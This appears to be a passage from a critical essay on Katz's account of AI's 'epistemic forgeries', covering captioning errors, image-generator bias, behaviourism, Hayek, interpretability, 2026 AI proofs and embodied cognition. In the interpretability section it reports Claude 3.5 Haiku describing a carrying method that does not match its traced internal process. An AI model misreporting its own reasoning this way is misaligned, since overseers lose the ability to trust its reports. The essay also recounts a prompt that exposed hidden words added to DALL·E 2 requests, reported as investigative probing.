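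This is good evidence that the network and people recognise objects differently. It is weaker evidence about which recognises them better, because the researchers searched for the network's worst mistakes but not for people's. They also found the network harder to fool about cats and dogs, which made up an unusually large share of its training photographs, and suggested that larger datasets might reduce the problem.

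### Katz's own test

Katz ran his own test on Show and Tell, a Google program that writes a one-sentence caption for a photograph. He chose pictures that people can't properly understand without some history. In one, a Palestinian man at a checkpoint lifts his shirt to show an Israeli soldier that he is unarmed. The program's caption was "A group of people standing on top of a snow covered slope". Another shows US marshals in 1960 escorting Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old African American girl, to a newly desegregated school. The program described it as "A group of men standing next to each other".

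These captions fail in different ways. The snow is an object-recognition error, which a better program could avoid without knowing anything about Palestine. The Ruby Bridges caption leaves out the girl as well as the history. Katz's best example is less striking. It is a 1960 photograph of black men in South Africa queuing to receive passbooks from white officials. The program called it "A black and white photograph of a group of people", which is accurate but misses everything that matters about the scene.

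A few hand-picked photographs can refute the claim that a program sees whatever people see, but they can't show how often it fails. Katz also doesn't report what people wrote about the same pictures. Someone who had never heard of school desegregation might describe only a girl walking with some men. The program learned from captions that paid workers had written for everyday photographs, so its captions may be bland partly because theirs were.

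Katz finds further evidence in how Google's researchers evaluated the program. *Show and Tell* (2014) describes paying two people to rate each caption on a four-point scale, from "unrelated" to free of errors. The raters typically agreed 65 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, the researchers averaged their scores. Katz thinks this averaging hides differences in social context and so helps to create the view from nowhere.

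That is a lot to conclude from one percentage. Two people choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, and many disagreements may have been about whether an error was minor. We also can't use the figure to connect disagreement with social position unless we know who the raters were. Katz's remark that viewers in Ramallah and London may see a checkpoint differently suggests a better test. Researchers could ask groups in both cities to rate the same captions and check whether people disagree more between the cities than within them.

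### More images, and whose

Katz expected the reply that a program with more training data would understand even these photographs. He answered that more labelled images wouldn't help, because nobody can divide photographs into ever finer categories until one of them fits Ruby Bridges. This is a good argument against a program that chooses from a fixed list of labels, but later systems don't need such a list. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP represents images and texts as points in the same mathematical space, with each picture close to words that suit it.

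A model trained on images and large amounts of text can, in principle, connect the marshals and the girl with text about desegregation. Katz would then be right that more labelled images were not enough, since the history came from the text, but wrong about how much this limits machines. Famous photographs are now a poor test, because a model may have been trained on them with their captions. A fairer test would give models and people the same unpublished photographs without captions.

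Offert and Phan also report stronger evidence about universality than Katz's captions, because researchers counted the results. When they asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 for a "CEO" or a "director", 97 per cent of the pictures showed people who looked white and male. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for making its pictures of people more diverse. Andy Baio, a Twitter user, then gave the program the unfinished request "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "black" and "female". He concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some users' requests and had left the model unchanged.

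A request that mentioned neither race nor sex had usually produced a white man, which is close to what Katz means by the view from nowhere. Offert and Phan think this happened because the model accurately reproduced the whiteness of Western visual culture, not because data was missing, so critics can no longer simply point to what a dataset lacks. But their evidence is about pictures, and it doesn't show whose values a language model expresses when it answers a moral or political question.

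### After the Riemann hypothesis

AI has since succeeded at some very hard intellectual work. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The month before, on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to the Xena Project, about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

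Machines now match or exceed people at some of the most demanding kinds of thinking, so to that extent the second forgery no longer fits Katz's own definition of a forgery. His evidence against it was mostly failures by particular systems, and later systems have overcome many of them. Katz knew of this risk, since he warned that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had tied his critique of AI to milestones such as chess.

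Katz could reply that proving a theorem is still solving an abstract problem. He objected in 2020 that AI's promoters move from success at such problems to claims about general intelligence, as Newell and Simon had done with GPS. Evidence from July 2026 gives this reply some support. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet scored poorly on simple puzzle games. That combination would be unexpected if intelligence were a single scale. But OpenAI tripled the game scores by changing two settings, so this gap is weak evidence of what machines can't do.

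Other critics look at how machines reach their answers. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that similar answers from people and language models hide seven differences in how they reach them, including differences in experience, motivation and values. A model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so they think plausibility takes the place of judgement. This can't limit what models achieve, because the same description applies to a model writing a correct proof. But it is a reason not to treat a model's success as a discovery about how people think. Treating it as one is the part of the second forgery that matters most for Katz's argument about the self.

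Usefulness doesn't refute Katz either, because he accepts that systems built on a false universality can be profitable. He cites Microsoft researchers who estimated that predicting clicks on advertisements 0.1 per cent more accurately could earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Mathematics is a harder case for him, because a proof valid in London is also valid in Ramallah, and a view from nowhere is roughly what mathematicians want. People in the two cities may disagree, however, about the right caption for the checkpoint photograph. If a program scored higher on it, that would only mean its captions more closely matched the judgements of whoever wrote or rated the captions.

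## Evidence from the history of ideas: markets, behaviourism and embodied minds

The third forgery, that AI reaches truth on its own, leaves out the people whose judgements a system depends on. In *Epistemic Forgeries*, Katz turns to the history of ideas and finds the same fiction in the economics of Friedrich Hayek and the psychology of B. F. Skinner. He then asks whether researchers with a different theory of the mind avoided it.

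### How the people disappear

Suppose a company trains a program to rank job applicants. Its engineers choose the data, perhaps ten years of personnel files, and what to reward, such as correctly predicting who stayed for two years. They also decide when to stop training, and later whether the rankings look right or the software needs revision. The company then announces that the program discovered for itself what makes a good employee, and that nobody can say how, because the answer lies in millions of numbers. A rejected applicant who wants a reason has nobody to ask, since the engineers can say they only set up the process and the managers can say they only followed its results.

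Katz caricatures this move with a scene from *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which an American president dreads choosing who will shelter in deep mineshafts to survive a nuclear war. Strangelove assures him that a computer could easily make the choice. Programmers would set it to select people for youth, health and fertility, and to include the top politicians and generals.

Katz objects to a 2018 *Washington Post* headline that asked how to hold AI accountable, because he thinks the question turns attention from institutions to "inert algorithmic boxes".

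### The market and the environment

Hayek argued that planners could not replace the market, because nobody knows enough to plan an economy. Knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who can't put much of it into words but reveal it when they respond to prices. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never hear about the flood. Hayek also concluded that capitalists could not rig the market, because the facts they would need "simply do not exist and are unavailable to anyone". Katz objects that this makes the richest people look as powerless as the poorest, so that no one has to answer for how society is arranged.

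Skinner wanted to change behaviour by adjusting people's surroundings, without considering their feelings or intentions. He foresaw the worry that experts in this science might manipulate everyone else, and replied that they "operate upon the environment, not upon people". Weizenbaum had little patience with this argument. When Skinner wrote that man now knows what must be done, Weizenbaum answered that this could only mean that Skinner knew.

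Katz finds both men's ideas in a 2018 *New York Times* essay by the mathematician Steven Strogatz about Google's game-playing programs. Strogatz imagined a successor called "AlphaInfinity" that could cure every disease and solve every scientific problem. People would sit at its feet without understanding why it was always right, and eventually their lack of insight would no longer bother them. Katz calls this standard neoliberal doctrine with the machine in place of the market.

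That reading is a little unfair to Strogatz, who gave up on understanding but added that people could check the oracle's predictions against experiments and observations. He also called the age of human insight a golden era, which sounds more like mourning than advocacy. But nobody in the passages Katz quotes decides which problems AlphaInfinity works on, and that is the important omission for the third forgery.

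### Resemblance and descent

The two parallels conflict. Skinner wanted experts to design environments for everyone else, while Hayek thought nobody knew enough to do that. AI companies are closer to Skinner, because a single laboratory can write the reward for a reinforcement-learning system, whereas prices arise from many buyers and sellers with their own aims. Katz does notice that the companies contradict themselves by praising decentralised processes while a few executives decide what counts as data. He can still fairly say that Hayek and Skinner share the excuse that the powerful only set the conditions.

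People can arrive at the same excuse independently, so a claim that one group got it from another needs evidence of borrowing. Katz has some evidence of borrowing from behaviourism. When *Nature* covered DeepMind's reinforcement-learning system, its commentator warned of "superstitious behavior", a phrase that goes back to a 1948 paper in which Skinner claimed that pigeons acted as if their movements had brought them food, although the food came regardless of what they did.

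But reinforcement learning has another ancestor in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system, such as a rocket or a factory, at the lowest cost. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to break such a problem into steps. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result, his equation is:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here, s is the present situation, a is an action, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V of a situation is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation. DQN learned with a version of this equation, which Bellman derived without relying on experiments with pigeons.

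Katz concedes in his notes that reinforcement learning also developed in other fields, and that some of its programs form internal representations that Skinner might have rejected. He replies that the public story is behaviourist whatever happens inside the program, because it presents intelligence as the product of rewards. This is a reasonable answer about publicity, but it places the behaviourist model of the self in what people say about the program rather than in the program itself. Reinforcement learning's origins in other fields do little to clear it of military ties, though, since Bellman did this work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force.

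Katz shows that the way people talk about AI resembles Hayek's market theory, but he doesn't show that any AI laboratory borrowed from Hayek. The direct borrowing he documents was by an economist and a marine general.

### Bureaucracy or black box

The excuse works best if neural networks are uniquely opaque, an idea Katz calls "a stretch". Weizenbaum was describing ordinary software when he compared a large program to a bureaucracy. Teams wrote such programs over many years, and by the time people used them, most of the original programmers had left and nobody understood the whole. Neural networks also run as software, with bugs, updates and hardware limits. Katz adds that many of them are versions of regression, an old statistical method that nobody calls indecipherable.

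The comparison holds for whole systems but not for their parts. A patient auditor can open any subroutine of a payroll program and find a rule that somebody wrote. A large network has millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and Katz admits that they may not yield an easily readable rule. A regression with five variables is easy to read largely because it has so few.

Researchers have begun to reduce this kind of opacity. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which didn't match the process the researchers had traced.

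So "forever indecipherable" is too strong, and Katz is right to distrust it. He is also right that deciphering a network wouldn't settle who is responsible for it. A complete trace of the hiring program might show which entry in an applicant's file lowered her score, but not why the company defined a good employee as one who stays for two years.

### A proof and its committee

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a result that at first seems to fit Strogatz's picture. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's blog post, traces the subject to 1954, when Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force. For decades nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's AI system proved it for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*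 (2026), the proof is 1,147 pages long.

The idea of a machine beyond understanding was already familiar when the Yang–Mills proof appeared. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, had asked that summer what would happen if AI produced answers that people can't understand. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, told Russian readers that nobody could fully make sense of the proof.

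The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so nobody has to take it on trust. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps for people to check by hand, but anyone with the files can repeat the computer's check.

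A computer can't determine whether the theorem in the file is the one announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run their own tests on any Lean code that an AI wrote. Five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross did this checking for Yang–Mills. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Earlier in November, Douglas and colleagues had been comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They then devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

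They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. This is a very good example for Katz, because a result looks like a machine's own achievement when its makers fail to mention the people it depends on. A similar dispute had arisen in September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research that followed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

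Katz also conflates whether a machine reached a result on its own with whether the result is true. The machine had help here, but its result is true. Crediting that help properly would correct the history of the theorem and leave the proof unchanged.

Physicists have also not become the gaping spectators Strogatz predicted. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent. When the organisers showed it the official solutions to the rest, it found subtle errors in them, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers a day, and the corrections are useful to him because he can follow them.

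Huxiu reports that researchers have used Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum physics, which neither an experiment nor a machine can verify. Anyone who accepted that approach because Astra had been right about other things really would be treating Astra as an oracle.

### Chairs, cells and office software

According to Katz, the third forgery depends on a model of the self in which people mainly respond to signals. Many of the researchers who rejected that model worked on embodied cognition, a family of theories in which thinking depends on having a body and acting in a situation.

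Dreyfus made an early version of the argument. He wrote that an object is a chair because of its place among tables, tired bodies and habits such as eating and giving lectures. If human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would be no good for sitting on. He thought that a program working from formal rules could not capture this background. Katz accepts much of this but asks where the background comes from. In the 1970s and 1980s the US Air Force paid Dreyfus and his brother Stuart to apply these ideas to training, and they recommended practice in a cockpit over listening to instructors. Katz remarks that such an account begins with the pilots already in midflight, and nobody asks where they are going or why.

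In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores proposed that computers should help people act rather than imitate their thinking. Flores had been economics minister in Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, where he started Cybersyn, a computer project for managing the economy. After the coup of 1973 the new regime jailed him, and he later went into exile. His and Winograd's example was the Coordinator, a program for arranging work between managers and their teams. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected that it let managers set tasks and deadlines for employees, but not the reverse.

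Winograd and Flores wrote that any new technology closes some possibilities as it opens others, and that their program's rigid categories were there to support action, not to model reality. This answers the charge that they had contradicted their own theory, but it doesn't address Suchman's complaint, which was about who could give orders to whom.

Philip Agre of MIT got stuck for another reason. He kept a diary of chores such as washing dishes and then set out to build a robot that would make breakfast. Human hands alone proved too complicated to simulate, and even without pressure from managers or generals, each simplification brought back the assumptions he was trying to escape.

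Winograd and Flores had also drawn on the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory of autopoiesis ("self-making") defines a living thing by its continual rebuilding of itself. In the usual account, a cell makes proteins by decoding information stored in its DNA. But the cell also needs proteins to keep its DNA intact enough to read, so the information can't lie in the DNA alone. Maturana and Varela concluded that decoding is an observer's description, and that the cell is only keeping itself going. They applied the same reasoning to whole organisms, arguing that "solving a task" describes how an experimenter sees an animal.

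The cell example shows that DNA is not enough by itself, but it is less clear that the example refutes computationalism. A computer's program also depends on hardware that keeps its memory intact, yet computers still process information.

Katz is more concerned with what became of the theory of autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela called love, by which they meant accepting other people beside us, essential to social life. The economist Milan Zeleny, who made an early formal model of autopoiesis, instead compared it to Hayek's self-organising market. Others later described businesses as living things, despite Maturana's protests.

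Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that people bring forth a shared world by living in it, and they drew on Buddhist practice to question the idea of a fixed self. Katz admires the book but points out that its map of the field names only men, and that the three wanted to prove their ideas by using them to help build intelligent machines, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks as their model.

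### Vacuum cleaners and armies

Brooks built robots without a central, stable picture of the world. Separate layers of control respond to the surroundings as the robot acts, and their interaction produces useful behaviour. His company iRobot used this approach in the Roomba vacuum cleaner. It also made the PackBot, which American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The military analyst Andrew Ilachinski applied similar ideas to whole battles. In *Artificial War* (2004), he gave simulated Red and Blue soldiers "personalities" that set how likely they were to react in various ways. Nobody programmed the movements of the force as a whole. Ilachinski described some of the patterns that emerged as "autopoietic skirmishes", because the formation lasted while individual soldiers kept changing places. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, wrote the foreword. He had quoted Hayek to argue that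 nobody can plan a war centrally, and in the 1990s he joined exercises that put marines alongside Wall Street traders.

An institute that the US Army created at the University of Southern California combined both traditions. Its training simulations surround soldiers with lifelike characters, and some use Newell's symbolic program Soar for the characters' reasoning. For one virtual police officer, researchers coded culture as "Iraqi vs. German". Katz concludes that a new theory of the mind can't produce substantively different systems without different social structures.

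An army's use of a theory doesn't make the theory false. Gunners, for example, rely on Newton's mechanics. If pilots learn more in a simulator than in a lecture, that slightly supports Dreyfus's view. But Katz's main claim is that embodied theories were not enough to change what people built, and the Coordinator and the PackBot are the right kind of evidence for that.

Katz's cases show that embodied ideas can serve managers and armies, not that they usually do. He chose the cases, and the American military funded so much computing research in these decades that almost any theory of the mind would have some military connection. Some of the borrowing was superficial. A platoon doesn't manufacture its soldiers as a cell makes its proteins, so Ilachinski's skirmishes are not autopoietic in the biologists' sense. Katz himself warns against overstating the change, since the military never consistently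 gave up its older language of command and control.

He also says, too sweepingly, that these researchers worked in a "desperately unsituated way", without examining the institutions around them. Winograd helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which campaigned in the 1980s against relying on computers in nuclear weapons systems. But, as Katz would expect, his politics didn't make the Coordinator any fairer to employees.

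Flores's career comes closest to testing Katz's conclusion, because he worked on computer systems for a socialist government and later sold software to businesses. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects drew on different theories, and the coup ended Cybersyn before anyone could see how it would turn out.

### Refusal

Katz calls for people to refuse AI together, including the concept, its forgeries and models of the self, and the institutions that sustain them. He doesn't ask for a better AI, and he shares the doubt Adam expressed when she wondered whether a feminist AI would be like a feminist fighter plane. He suggests dissolving the partnerships behind AI and using their resources to repair communities and restore land. Following the anthropologist Audra Simpson, he thinks refusal can be productive because it makes room for other alliances. He compares it to a scene in *Moby-Dick*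 in which Captain Ahab turns down an invitation to board the *Bachelor*, a ship overflowing with valuable whale oil.

Katz's history gives him some grounds for refusing the institutions, since he argues that they shaped what even sympathetic researchers built. It gives him less reason to attack the concept, because if the label is as hollow as he says, AI's backers could continue the same projects under another name.

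The Yang–Mills committee did something more modest by testing a company's result against its members' own standards and objecting to the missing credit. After criticism for withholding OpenAI's files during the review, the members released everything they still held and said that physicists should settle the policy in open discussion. Katz would probably not be satisfied, because he argues that experts who offer to oversee AI on society's behalf help to keep it going, and the committee is now recruiting more of them.
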